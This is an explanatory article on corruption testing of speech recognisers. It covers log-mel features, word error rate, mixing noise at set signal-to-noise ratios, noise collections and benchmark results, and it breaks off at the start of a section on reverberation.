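# Audio corruptions in speech robustness testing: noise, reverberation, speed change, pitch shift and spectral distortion at graded severity

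## Speech features, recognisers and the idea of a corruption test

An automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, or recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. Recognisers make few mistakes on clean recordings of people reading aloud and many more elsewhere. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists error rates from around 2023–24 that range from 1.4% of words for audiobooks to 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. But these recordings differ in many ways at once. At a dinner party, the room echoes, plates clatter, and people interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't identify which of these differences causes the extra errors.

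In a corruption test, the tester takes clean recordings whose correct transcripts are known, damages them in one controlled way, runs the recogniser on both versions and counts the extra errors. The speaker and the words are the same in both versions, so the damage must account for the extra errors. Testers most often add background noise or room echo, change the speed, shift the pitch, or distort the spectrum by filtering, clipping or compression. Each of these changes the recogniser's input differently.

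### From waveform to features

A computer stores sound as a list of air-pressure measurements taken at regular intervals. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate, and a recording can only contain frequencies up to half that rate. Speech research mostly uses 16,000 samples per second (16 kHz), which covers frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. Traditional telephone lines use 8 kHz, so they lose everything above 4,000 Hz, including much of the hiss that marks an [s]. Whisper, the recogniser OpenAI introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), works on audio resampled to 16 kHz.

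Raw samples are awkward input for a recogniser because there are 16,000 a second, and the same vowel said twice produces two quite different sequences of values. Most recognisers instead start from a record of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and how that changes over time.

The first step cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. At 16 kHz a frame holds 400 samples, and a second of speech yields 100 frames. Each frame is short enough that the mouth barely moves, but long enough for a man's vocal folds to open and close about three times. A window function fades each frame in and out, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies that were not in the speech.

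Next, a Fourier transform breaks each frame into its component frequencies. The sequence of transformed frames is the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). With 25-millisecond frames, it can separate frequencies that are at best roughly 40 Hz apart.

That is finer than a recogniser needs at high frequencies, where human hearing is coarse too. The mel scale approximates how far apart two pitches sound:

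$$m = 1127 \ln\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

where $f$ is the frequency in Hz. In lecture slides for a course at Edinburgh, Tang, in *Speech Signal Analysis*, illustrates it with two pairs of tones, 300 and 310 Hz, then 2,000 and 2,010 Hz. The formula puts about 11 mels between the first two and only 4 between the second. A mel filter bank is a row of overlapping triangular filters spaced evenly in mels, so that in Hz they become wider and farther apart as frequency rises. Each filter adds up the power in its own stretch of the spectrum, and the last step takes the logarithm of each sum:

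$$S(i,t) = \log\left(\sum_k |X(t,k)|^2 \, M_i(k) + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $X(t,k)$ is the STFT at frame $t$ and frequency $k$, $M_i(k)$ is the weight of filter $i$ at that frequency, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite in silence. Tran, Kashyap and Pathirana (2026), in *Quantifying Quanvolutional Neural Networks Robustness for Speech in Healthcare Applications*, used 40 filters and set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-10}$. The recognisers that Jurafsky and Martin describe use 80 or 128 filters. The resulting grid is the log-mel spectrogram. With 80 filters, ten seconds of speech become 1,000 columns of 80 values.

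The logarithm strongly affects how a corruption changes the features. If a cheap microphone halves the power in some band, the log value for that band drops by the same amount in every frame, loud or quiet. But noise adds its power to the speech before the logarithm is taken, so it changes quiet parts much more than loud ones. Suppose noise of power 10 falls on a band where the speech has power 1,000. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm), the band goes from 30 to 30.04. Where the speech has power 1, the same noise takes the band from 0 to 10.4. Droppo, Deng and Acero (2001), in *Evaluation of the SPLICE Algorithm on the Aurora2 Database*, traced the nonlinear relation between clean and noisy features to this logarithm, and their noise-removal method, SPLICE, approximates that relation piece by piece.

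Older recognisers also applied a discrete cosine transform to the log-mel values of each frame, producing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). Engineers typically kept the first 13, which describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and discarded the rest, which describe its fine ripple. *Acoustic features for speech processing* (2026), a blog post, explains that the coefficients are also nearly uncorrelated with each other, which suited the Gaussian mixture models used at the time. Neural networks cope well with correlated inputs, so most now take the log-mel values directly. This change matters for corruption testing because each MFCC is a weighted sum over all the bands. Damage to one band therefore affects the whole set of MFCCs, but only that band's values in a log-mel spectrogram.

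### Pitch and formants

Speech has two sets of frequencies that are easy to confuse. The first comes from the vocal folds. When they are close together, air from the lungs makes them vibrate, as the phonetics chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes. All English vowels rely on this vibration. Its rate is the fundamental frequency (F0), which listeners hear as pitch. The second set comes from the throat, mouth and nose, which act as a resonating tube and strengthen some frequencies more than others. These resonances are called formants and appear as peaks in the spectrum.

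Suppose a man says the neutral vowel at the start of "about" with an F0 of 120 Hz. His vocal folds produce energy at 120 Hz and at its multiples (240, 360, 480 and so on), which are called harmonics. His vocal tract, in its relaxed shape, has formants near 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz, so the harmonics at 480, 1,440, 1,560 and 2,520 Hz are strong and the ones between the formants are weak. If he raises his pitch to 150 Hz and keeps his mouth still, the harmonics move but the formants don't, so the vowel stays the same. Moving his tongue while holding the pitch shifts the formants and changes the vowel.

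In English, the formants carry most of what identifies a word, and F0 carries intonation and a good deal about who is speaking. In Mandarin, a change of pitch can also change the word. The earliest speech-recognising machine, a 1920s toy dog called Radio Rex, needed only one formant. Jurafsky and Martin describe how it jumped when energy at 500 Hz, roughly the first formant of the vowel in "Rex", released a spring.

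The mel filter bank is designed to preserve formants more than harmonics. The notes of one *Speech Recognition Course* describe it as a way to smooth out the variation that harmonics cause. With 40 filters spread up to 8,000 Hz, a filter near 2,500 Hz is about 400 Hz wide at its base, so it blurs three harmonics of the man's voice into one peak. The smoothing is incomplete, so a log-mel spectrogram mostly records formants but retains some pitch information. A child with an F0 of 300 Hz has harmonics too far apart for the lower filters to merge, and a bank of 80 or 128 narrower filters leaves traces of single harmonics even in a man's voice.

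### How a recogniser gets from features to words

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) sorts current recognisers into three families. Models trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) label each frame with a letter, a word piece or a "blank", independently of the labels given to other frames, then merge repeats and drop the blanks. A transducer (RNN-T) adds a second network that takes in the text produced so far, and it can transcribe while the audio is still arriving. In an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper, the encoder converts a whole stretch of audio into an internal representation, and the decoder then produces the text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Large audio language models, reviewed in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), can be added as a fourth family. In these, a small module called the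 projector feeds the output of an acoustic encoder into a general-purpose language model.

The families differ in how strong a language prior they have, meaning how far they expect some word sequences over others whatever the audio contains. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) writes out what Whisper's decoder computes at each step:

$$p_i = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, h, c)$$

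The probability of the next token $y_i$ depends on the tokens already produced ($y_{<i}$), the encoded audio ($h$) and some instruction tokens ($c$). When the audio is clear, $h$ determines the choice of token. As the audio gets worse, $h$ constrains the choice less, and the output depends more on the preceding words. If noise covers the end of "she poured a cup of…", a model with a strong prior will probably write "tea". This is often right, but if the word was "glue", nothing in the transcript shows the error. A CTC model without a separate language model is more likely to produce a misspelling, which a human reader can spot.

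Recognition errors can extend well beyond a single word. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that recognisers given speech cut off mid-sentence added fluent endings that nobody had spoken. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), a study of people whose speech is hard to understand because of impaired muscle control, reports a more extreme case. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model built around a language model, got stuck in a repeating loop and produced some 4,019 words for one eight-word recording. The study treats such output as a tendency on the most degraded speech and does not claim a rule about whole architectures, which seems suitably cautious.

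### Counting the errors

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the recogniser's output with the reference transcript so as to need the fewest edits, then counts three kinds: words substituted ($S$), words deleted ($D$) and words inserted ($I$). With $N$ words in the reference,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the reference is "the ferry leaves at nine tonight" and the output is "ferry leaves at five to night". The missing "the" is one deletion, and "five" for "nine" is one substitution. "To night" for "tonight" counts as two errors, a substitution and an insertion. The total is four errors against six reference words, a WER of 67%.

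The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. Without spaces, the ferry sentence has 27 letters. The output drops three and changes two, so the CER is 18.5%. Splitting "tonight" no longer counts as an error because spaces are ignored. For this reason, researchers prefer CER for Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words, and for Korean, where spacing varies from writer to writer. CER and WER values are not comparable.

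WER can exceed 100%. Substitutions and deletions together can never outnumber the reference words, so any figure above 100% must involve insertions. Gemini's output of 4,019 words for an eight-word reference gives a WER of at least 50,000%. One such output can dominate the average for a whole test set, so the dysarthria study computed the error rate for each recording separately and capped it.

Noise can cause different kinds of recognition failure, which a tester can distinguish by the mix of errors but not by the total. In the evaluation of a voice-driven memory assistant, *REMORA* (2026), background noise raised the error rate almost entirely through substitutions. Tay and colleagues inserted short bursts of noise between stretches of Japanese conversation, and the average CER of seven recognisers rose from 19.7% to 138.7%. A CER that high requires the recognisers to insert a great deal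 of text that nobody spoke.

Some counted errors are not misheard words. In *REMORA*'s test of mixed Hindi and English speech, the references were in Devanagari script and the recogniser wrote in Latin letters, so much of the measured error came from the difference in script. Evaluators normally standardise capitals, punctuation and number formats before they count errors. Two studies that do this differently will get different WERs from the same output.

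### What counts as a corruption

A corruption is a change to the audio that preserves the spoken words, and therefore the correct transcript, and is not tuned to fool a particular model. Papers use different terms for changes that preserve the words. Tay and colleagues call them "transcript-preserving" augmentations, *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) calls them "content-preserving" perturbations, and *SNAP-UQ* (2025), which deals with single spoken commands, calls them "label-preserving" degradations. A severity level is one of a few fixed strengths at which the tester applies the corruption. For added noise, the strength is usually set by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is speech power over noise power, expressed in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equal, and at 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark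 Optimization in ASR Models* provides noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB. A corruption sweep is a test that runs one recogniser on the same speech at every level of one or more corruptions.

The term "preserving" needs some care at high severity. With enough noise, nobody can hear the words that are still in the transcript, so missing them shouldn't count against a recogniser. Human listeners can check whether the speech is still intelligible. Annotators who transcribed samples from the benchmark of Tay and colleagues had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of that material was still intelligible.

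The second half of the definition separates corruptions from adversarial perturbations. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the difference into two formulas for a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and its correct label $y$. Robustness to corruptions is an average over a set $C$ of possible corruptions $c$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right]$$

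Adversarial robustness is a worst case, over every small addition $\delta$ within a size limit $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y)$$

Random hiss at 20 dB is a corruption, whereas hiss of the same loudness computed from the recogniser's internals to cause as many errors as possible is an attack. A recogniser that withstands one does not necessarily withstand the other. Among the nine English recognisers in the main comparison by Shah and colleagues, the large Whisper model degraded least under corruptions and the large wav2vec 2.0 (a CTC model) degraded most. Under attacks computed separately for each recording and model, wav2vec 2.0 did best of the nine, with a rise in WER of 31 points against Whisper's 54. A single robustness score that combined corruptions and attacks would hide this difference.

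Accents, age and speech disorders differ from audio corruptions because they belong to the speaker, and no clean version of the same recording exists. For accented English, Shah and colleagues subtract the WER on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, from the WER on accented speech, so they are comparing different people reading different sentences. The result is still informative about the recogniser, but it doesn't isolate one cause. Disfluency (such as an "um", a restart or a half-finished word) changes what the speaker said, and transcribers disagree on whether a correct transcript should include it.

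Speed change and pitch shift are borderline cases. They imitate differences between speakers, but they count as corruptions because the tester applies them to a clean recording whose transcript stays valid.

### From noisy digits to graded benchmarks

Researchers ran corruption sweeps before the term existed. In 2000 Hirsch and Pearce published Aurora-2, a test built for a European effort to standardise the part of a recogniser that would run on a mobile phone. They took strings of spoken digits, added recorded noises at SNRs from 20 dB down to −5 dB, and passed some of the speech through a filter that imitated a different channel. The ISLRN registry entry for *AURORA Project Database 2.0* mentions an additional test set whose noises do not match those in the training data.

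Droppo and colleagues reported a full sweep on it in 2001. With a recogniser trained on clean speech and their SPLICE method removing noise, the overall WER went as follows:

| Condition | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1.0 |
| 20 dB | 2.1 |
| 15 dB | 4.0 |
| 10 dB | 8.4 |
| 5 dB | 20.0 |
| 0 dB | 46.6 |
| −5 dB | 79.5 |

Errors roughly double with each step down to 5 dB, so a tester who had stopped at 15 dB would have thought the problem nearly solved. SPLICE also did worse on unfamiliar noises. It had learned its corrections from the four noises in test set A, and at 5 dB its WER was 15% on those and 24% on the four new noises in set B. Later benchmarks have again shown that a recogniser's score on corruptions it was trained on is a poor predictor of its score on others.

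Digits were too easy a vocabulary to represent speech in general. Hirsch (2001), in *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, applied the Aurora design to newspaper sentences with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The Institute for Signal and Information Processing, which supplied the baseline recogniser, planned to measure the effect of six noises, a lower sampling rate, a second microphone and data compression. Later datasets were mostly more realistic and more specialised. *A Categorization of Robust Speech Processing Datasets* (Le Roux and Vincent, 2014) lists one set for aircraft noise, several for cars, the CHiME sets for household noise and the REVERB set for echoing rooms. Each was useful for its own condition, but Shah and colleagues fairly complain that developers reported results on different sets, so nobody could compare one recogniser's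 robustness with another's.

The remedy came from computer vision. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to a standard set of test photographs, each at five severity levels. They published the result as a fixed benchmark, ImageNet-C, and asked researchers not to train on it. They acknowledged that speech researchers had tested corruptions earlier, citing Aurora, and remarked that speech researchers had always cared more about common corruptions than about attacks.

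Audio researchers in turn adopted their format. *SNAP-UQ* includes a set of spoken commands corrupted at severities 1 to 5. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025) applies 15 corruptions at five severities to video and its soundtrack together, and *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) cites ImageNet-C as a precedent for its tests of fake-voice detectors. Tran and colleagues adopted the scoring as well, testing models that recognise emotion and voice disorders on four corruptions at six severities.

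The two most important benchmarks for speech recognition itself are Speech Robust Bench (SRB) and WildASR. SRB, which Shah and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025, includes 114 perturbations of English and Spanish speech, along with real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. WildASR, which Tay and colleagues released in March 2026, applies five kinds of acoustic degradation to real speech in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and separately tests speaker differences and difficult language.

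## Background noise

Adding background noise is the oldest of the standard corruptions and the simplest to apply. The tester scales a recording of noise to a chosen level relative to a clean speech recording, then adds the two. Sound waves in air also add, so the result is close to what one microphone would have picked up with the noise playing nearby.

### Mixing speech and noise

The procedure has five steps:

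1. Pick a noise clip, usually at random from a collection.
2. Cut the clip if it is longer than the speech, or repeat it if it is shorter.
3. Compute the average power of the speech, $P_s$, and of the noise, $P_n$, by squaring every sample and taking the mean.
4. Multiply every noise sample by a gain $g$.
5. Add the scaled noise to the speech, sample by sample.

The gain follows from the definition of SNR. Multiplying the samples by $g$ multiplies their power by $g^2$, so the tester needs $P_s / (g^2 P_n) = 10^{\text{SNR}/10}$, which gives

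$$g = \sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n \cdot 10^{\text{SNR}/10}}}$$

If the speech has a power of 0.01, the noise has a power of 0.04 and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB, the gain applied to the noise is $g = \sqrt{0.01 / (0.04 \times 10)} \approx 0.158$. The scaled noise has a power of 0.001, a tenth of the speech power, which gives the 10 dB ratio. The gain would be 0.05 for 20 dB and 0.5 for 0 dB.

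Shah and colleagues made the noisy recordings in SRB this way, with a new random clip for each recording. They generated white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies, by drawing a random number from a normal distribution for each audio sample in the speech and scaling the results.

Step 2 can make sounds in the noise clip repeat. The clips in ESC-50, one of the collections they used, last five seconds, while the average LibriSpeech test recording lasts more than seven, so a dog that barks once in the clip may bark twice in the test. Step 5 can push the sum past the largest value the file format allows, which clips the peaks and adds a second corruption to the noise. Turning both signals down by the same factor prevents this and leaves the SNR unchanged.

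### What "10 dB" leaves open

The SNR formula uses a single value for speech power, which depends on whether pauses are included. If someone speaks with a power of 0.02 for half of a recording and is silent for the other half, the average power over the whole file is 0.01, so noise with a power of 0.001 gives an SNR of 10 dB. The SNR while the person is speaking is 13 dB. A tester who measured only the active speech would double the noise power and also report 10 dB.

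The torchaudio function that Shah and colleagues used averages signal power over the whole file, including pauses. This makes little difference for audiobooks, where pauses are short. In one side of a phone call, where the speaker may be silent three quarters of the time, the signal-to-noise ratio during speech is about 6 dB higher than the ratio requested.

Hirsch and Pearce dealt with this problem in Aurora-2 with a telecommunications standard that measures the speech level only where somebody is speaking. They also passed the speech and the noise through a telephone filter before comparing their powers, so the result is a frequency-weighted SNR. The weighting matters most for noise at frequencies where speech has little power. Inside a car, for example, much of the noise can be a rumble below 100 Hz. If the rumble accounts for 99% of the noise power, a recording with an unweighted SNR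 of 0 dB has an SNR of about 20 dB at speech frequencies.

Pauses in the noise have the opposite effect to pauses in the speech. A half-second bark in an otherwise silent five-second clip has ten times the clip's average power. At a nominal 10 dB, the bark is therefore as strong as the speech, and the other four and a half seconds are clean. The recogniser may miss the word that overlaps the bark and get the rest right, whereas steady fan noise at the same nominal SNR would affect every word a little.

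*VOCALBENCH-DF* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a test of systems that answer spoken questions, uses fixed noise levels instead of fixed SNRs: −35, −25 and −15 dB for white noise, and −20, −15 and −10 dB for music and for other people talking. Levels in digital audio are normally measured relative to the loudest signal a file can hold, so −15 dB is louder than −35 dB. The SNR therefore depends on how loud the recorded voice is. White noise at −25 dB gives an SNR of 5 dB for a voice recorded at −20 dB, and −5 dB for a voice recorded at −30 dB. This is arguably more realistic, since a fan is equally loud whoever is talking. But it mixes the effect of the noise with the effect of the recording level, and readers can't convert the results to SNRs unless they know how loud the speech was.

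### How noise changes the features

Noise raises weak mel bands much more than strong ones. If the speech in a band is $r$ decibels above the noise, the band's value rises by

$$10 \log_{10}\left(1 + 10^{-r/10}\right)$$

decibels. For a few values of $r$, this gives:

| Speech relative to noise in the band | Rise in the log-mel value |
|---|---|
| 20 dB above | 0.04 dB |
| 10 dB above | 0.4 dB |
| Equal | 3.0 dB |
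| 10 dB below | 10.4 dB |
| 20 dB below | 20.0 dB |

If the speech in a frequency band is 20 dB below the noise, adding the noise raises the band to the noise level, and its value carries almost no information about the speech. A single recording at an SNR of 10 dB contains both such bands and nearly unchanged ones, because the SNR is an average over loud vowels, weak consonants and everything between.

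Background noise flattens the spectrogram. For example, a vowel might have a formant peak at 30 dB and a valley beside it at 5 dB, a contrast of 25 dB. Adding noise at 15 dB in both bands barely changes the peak, which rises to 30.1 dB, but lifts the valley to 15.4 dB, so the contrast shrinks to under 15 dB. With noise at 25 dB, the contrast is about 6 dB. The formant stays at the same frequency but stands out much less.

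Noise also fills the short silences within speech. To say [p], [t] or [k], a speaker briefly blocks the air and then releases it, and the silence before the burst helps to identify the sound. Noise covers weak consonants, such as the [f] in "fin" and the "th" in "thin", at much lower levels than it covers vowels, so a recogniser can confuse two words even in a recording that sounds clear enough.

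The formula describes an average. In any one frame, speech and noise may partly reinforce or cancel each other. With speech 10 dB above the noise at a single frequency, the combined value can fall anywhere from 3.3 dB below the clean value to 2.4 dB above it. A mel filter sums several frequencies, which evens out only some of this scatter. Subtracting the exact average noise level therefore wouldn't recover the clean features.

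### Kinds of noise

Two noises at the same SNR can do very different amounts of damage, depending on how their power is distributed over frequency and time.

White noise especially obscures consonants because speech has most of its power below about 1,000 Hz, while white noise is equally strong at all frequencies. The mel filters make this imbalance worse. A filter near 4,000 Hz is about four times as wide as one near 500 Hz, so it collects about four times as much white noise, or 6 dB more. Steady environmental noise, such as a fan or an engine, usually has most of its power at low frequencies, so it obscures consonants less.

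The notes in music can coincide with the harmonics of a voice, but the speech is audible between notes and beats. Babble, the sound of many people talking at once, leaves fewer such gaps. The voices merge into a murmur with roughly the same spectrum as speech, so it masks the formants well.

A single competing talker pauses for breath and has spectral valleys, which give a recogniser many clear glimpses of the target voice. But the interference consists of words, so the recogniser may transcribe the wrong person. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen et al., 2025), a Chinese benchmark for spoken-dialogue systems, argues that background speech from one or several people can interfere more than babble because more of its meaning comes through. Competing speech also fits the definition of a corruption less well than hiss does. When both voices are equally strong, nothing in the audio need indicate which one the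 tester meant, so a complete and accurate transcript of the other voice would count as wrong.

Liu and colleagues directly compared three kinds of background noise. They had a speech recogniser transcribe questions spoken by a synthetic voice, passed the transcripts to the language model GPT-4o and checked its answers. The table gives the accuracy at each noise level as a percentage of the accuracy without noise.

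| Noise | Level | With wav2vec 2.0 (base) | With Whisper (large-v3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | −35 dB | 89 | 100 |
| | −25 dB | 57 | 94 |
| | −15 dB | 9 | 70 |
| Music | −20 dB | 91 | 99 |
| | −15 dB | 84 | 98 |
| | −10 dB | 69 | 97 |
| Other talkers | −20 dB | 84 | 98 |
| | −15 dB | 70 | 94 |
| | −10 dB | 51 | 89 |

At −15 dB, a level used for all three kinds of noise, white noise does by far the most damage with either recogniser, followed by other talkers and then music. That level is labelled "severe" for white noise but "medium" for the other two, so comparing the three at "medium" would make white noise seem much milder than it is at equal strength. GPT-4o can often guess a misheard word from the rest of the question, so the figures probably understate how many words the recognisers got wrong.

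A tester should use more than one kind of noise, because a system can handle some kinds well and others badly. In the same study, GPT-4o-audio, which takes in sound directly, kept 96% of its accuracy with music and 97% with other talkers, but only 20% with white noise. Most of the other systems kept more than 85% in white noise. Liu and colleagues do not explain this drop.

Automatic measures of audio quality rank the noises differently again. Shah and colleagues estimated the quality of each mixture with two programs that predict listeners' ratings. PESQ compares the recording with the clean original, while DNSMOS uses only the corrupted version. They rescaled the scores so that higher means worse and the average is 50. At 0 dB, white noise scored 117 on DNSMOS and a competing talker only 39. White noise at 30 dB, a faint hiss, also scored worse than the competing talker at 0 dB. The PESQ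 scores at 0 dB were much closer, at 86 for white noise and 81 for the competing talker. This is probably because a second voice is itself clean speech, so it is hard to detect as a corruption without the original for comparison.

### Noise collections

Most testers take their noise from a few public collections. Shah and colleagues used four:

| Collection | Recordings | Hours | Average length | Contents |
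|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | 2,000 | 2.8 | 5 seconds | Short everyday sounds, such as dogs, rain and door knocks |
| MUSAN | 2,016 | 108.5 | 3 minutes | Music, speech and assorted noises |
| WHAM! (test part) | 3,000 | 9 | 11 seconds | Cafés, restaurants and bars |
| MS-SNSD (test part) | 51 | 0.7 | 49 seconds | Household, office and public noise |

The total size of a noise corpus matters less than it seems. Most of MUSAN is music and speech, and Shah and colleagues used it for the music and competing talkers in SRB as well as for environmental noise. But the test part of MS-SNSD is so small that each noise turns up about 50 times across the 2,620 recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set, so one unusually harmful noise could shift the average.

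Other testers combine noise sources to suit their purpose. Li and colleagues took white noise and babble from the Noise-92 collection, and street noise, birdsong and background music from a noise-removal competition. For background talkers, they placed clean Chinese speech in a simulated room. *AVROBUSTBENCH*, which tests event recognition in video, uses rain, wind, sirens and crowds from Freesound, a public sound library, and varies the recording from one video to the next. Developers train on some of the same public collections, so a test may include noises the recogniser was trained on.

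### Noise ladders

A noise ladder is the set of levels at which a tester adds noise. The main ones compare as follows:

| Test | Kinds of noise | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora-2 | Eight recorded noises | SNR of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB |
| Shah and colleagues | White noise, environmental noise, music, competing talkers | SNR of 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB |
| Li and colleagues | White noise, babble, real-world noise with and without reverberation, one background talker, several background talkers | SNR of 20, 15, 10, 5, 0 and −5 dB |
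| Liu and colleagues | White noise, music, other talkers | Fixed levels from −35 to −10 dB |

The entry for Shah and colleagues comes from their parameter table, but their main text lists the SNRs for environmental noise as 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The two versions differ most at the hardest level, where the noise has the same power as the speech in the table and a tenth of it in the main text. The table lists 40 to 10 dB for adversarial attacks, so the main text may give those values for environmental noise by mistake. Anyone comparing new results with theirs should check the published audio.

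Signal-to-noise levels spaced 10 dB apart are too coarse to show where recognition breaks down. In the Aurora-2 results from 2001, for example, WER rose from 8.4% at 10 dB to 46.6% at 0 dB. At 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the power of the speech and barely affects a good modern recogniser. An average over all the levels therefore depends heavily on how many easy ones the tester included.

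Low signal-to-noise ratios need to be checked with human listeners, because at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech, and at −20 dB it would have a hundred times. Liu and colleagues had people listen to a tenth of their recordings of each kind and rate from 0 to 1 whether the meaning came through. The average ratings were 0.94 for white noise, 0.95 for music and 0.96 for other talkers, so people could follow nearly all of the speech.

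### How much error noise causes

Developers test speech recognisers at several noise levels because the one that makes the fewest errors on nearly clean audio may not be the best in heavy noise. For OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, researchers added white noise or pub chatter to LibriSpeech recordings and compared Whisper with 14 other recognisers, most of them trained on LibriSpeech. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB, which is nearly clean, many of the others made fewer errors than Whisper. They deteriorated faster as the pub noise grew stronger, and below 10 dB Whisper did better than all of them.

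Shah and colleagues covered more recent systems, though their main results average over all noise levels. Their measure, normalised WER degradation (NWERD), is the rise in WER relative to clean speech, divided by an estimate of how much the noise lowers audio quality. Lower values are better, and they aren't percentage points of WER.

| Recogniser | Language | Environmental noise | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
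| Whisper large-v2 | English | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | English | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Canary 1B | English | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Whisper base | English | 8.7 | 9.6 |
| HuBERT XL | English | 15.5 | 16.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | English | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Spanish | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| Canary 1B | Spanish | 17.4 | 7.6 |

The best English systems are several times more resistant to noise than wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, but no system is best on both white and environmental noise. Whisper large-v2 does better than Parakeet on environmental noise and worse on white noise. White noise gets a worse quality estimate than environmental noise at the same SNR, so its errors count for less after the division. Similar values in the two columns therefore don't mean that the two kinds of noise cause equally many errors.

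By this measure, environmental noise degrades Whisper's performance about four times as much in Spanish as in English. The speakers and recordings also differ, so language may not be the only reason. Still, a developer who had tested only in English would have expected Whisper to handle noise in Spanish much better than it does.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* reports that behaviour specific to public benchmarks, such as reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts, can persist in several recognisers after testers add noise to the recordings. Those recognisers' scores on the noisy recordings may therefore still overstate how well they handle unfamiliar speech.

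### Noise between stretches of speech

Tay and colleagues' noise gap test inserts noise between stretches of speech, whereas the tests so far add it over the speech. They added three or five bursts of steady synthetic noise to each recording, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, for a total of 0.6 to 2 seconds of extra sound. The words stay as clear as they were, so the number and length of the bursts describe the severity of this corruption, and SNR doesn't.

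Seven recognisers were tested on sentences read aloud and on spontaneous conversation. The table gives the average word error rate (WER) for English and character error rate (CER) for the other languages.

| Language | Read, clean (%) | Read, noise gap (%) | Conversation, clean (%) | Conversation, noise gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.1 | 6.7 | 19.9 | 87.6 |
| Chinese | 7.8 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 24.9 |
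| Japanese | 5.1 | 10.0 | 19.7 | 138.7 |
| Korean | 5.9 | 12.8 | 19.5 | 140.5 |

Error rates above 100% require inserted text. For Korean conversation, the recognisers must have added at least 40 characters for every 100 that people spoke. The true number is probably much higher. If they transcribed the speech about as well as before, with some 20 errors per 100 characters, they added about 120 because of the gaps. Tay and colleagues chose this test because earlier research had linked invented text to long stretches without speech. A burst of noise contains no speech to transcribe, but a recogniser with a strong language prior can still produce a plausible phrase.

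The large difference between conversation and reading may be partly due to the test's design. The number of gaps doesn't depend on the length of the recording, so a two-word reply gets as much noise as a long sentence. If each gap causes the model to invent a few words, the error rate will rise most where the reference transcript is shortest, and conversation has many short replies. This can't be the full explanation, because the error rate for Chinese conversation rose by only about 10 points.

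Individual recognisers also varied widely around these averages. On Korean sentences read aloud, the error rate of Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 12.7% to 40.0%, and that of Scribe V1, a commercial system from ElevenLabs, rose from 5.6% to 17.8%. The error rates of the other five rose by 0.4 to 4.2 points. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate barely changed on the Korean sentences, but in conversation it averaged 61.2% across the four languages.

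## Reverberation

Reverberation consists of delayed copies of the speech itself, reflected by the surfaces of a room, whereas background noise comes from other sources. A microphone across a table picks up the voice directly, then its reflections off the tabletop, walls and ceiling, and then many overlapping reflections that have bounced repeatedly. To add reverberation to a clean recording, a tester needs a description of how the room carries sound from the speaker to the microphone.

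### The room impulse response

A room impulse response (RIR) is what a microphone in a room records when a single click is played there. SpeechBrain's *Environmental Corruption*, a tutorial for an open-source speech toolkit, explains that each peak in the response is one copy of the click reaching the microphone. The direct sound arrives first. Early reflections, which have bounced off one or two surfaces, follow over the next few tens of milliseconds and still form separate peaks. Later reflections arrive so densely that they merge into a late tail, which decays roughly exponentially.

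If the speaker is 2 metres from the microphone, the direct sound takes about 6 milliseconds to arrive. Sound that travels 5 metres by bouncing off a wall arrives about 9 milliseconds later.

Each sample of a speech recording acts like a tiny click of its own size. The room responds to every one of them, and the microphone records the sum. The operation that computes this sum is convolution, written $y = x * h$:

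$$y[n] = \sum_k h[k]\, x[n-k]$$

Here $x$ is the clean speech, $h$ is the impulse response and $y$ is the reverberant speech. At a sampling rate of 16 kHz, if $h$ were 1 at the start, 0.5 at sample 160 and 0 elsewhere, each output sample would be the current input sample plus half of the one 10 milliseconds earlier. A real response lasting half a second has 8,000 values, so each output sample mixes 8,000 input samples. Using a single fixed response is accurate only if nobody moves, because the true response changes when a speaker turns their head or walks about.

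### Measured and simulated rooms

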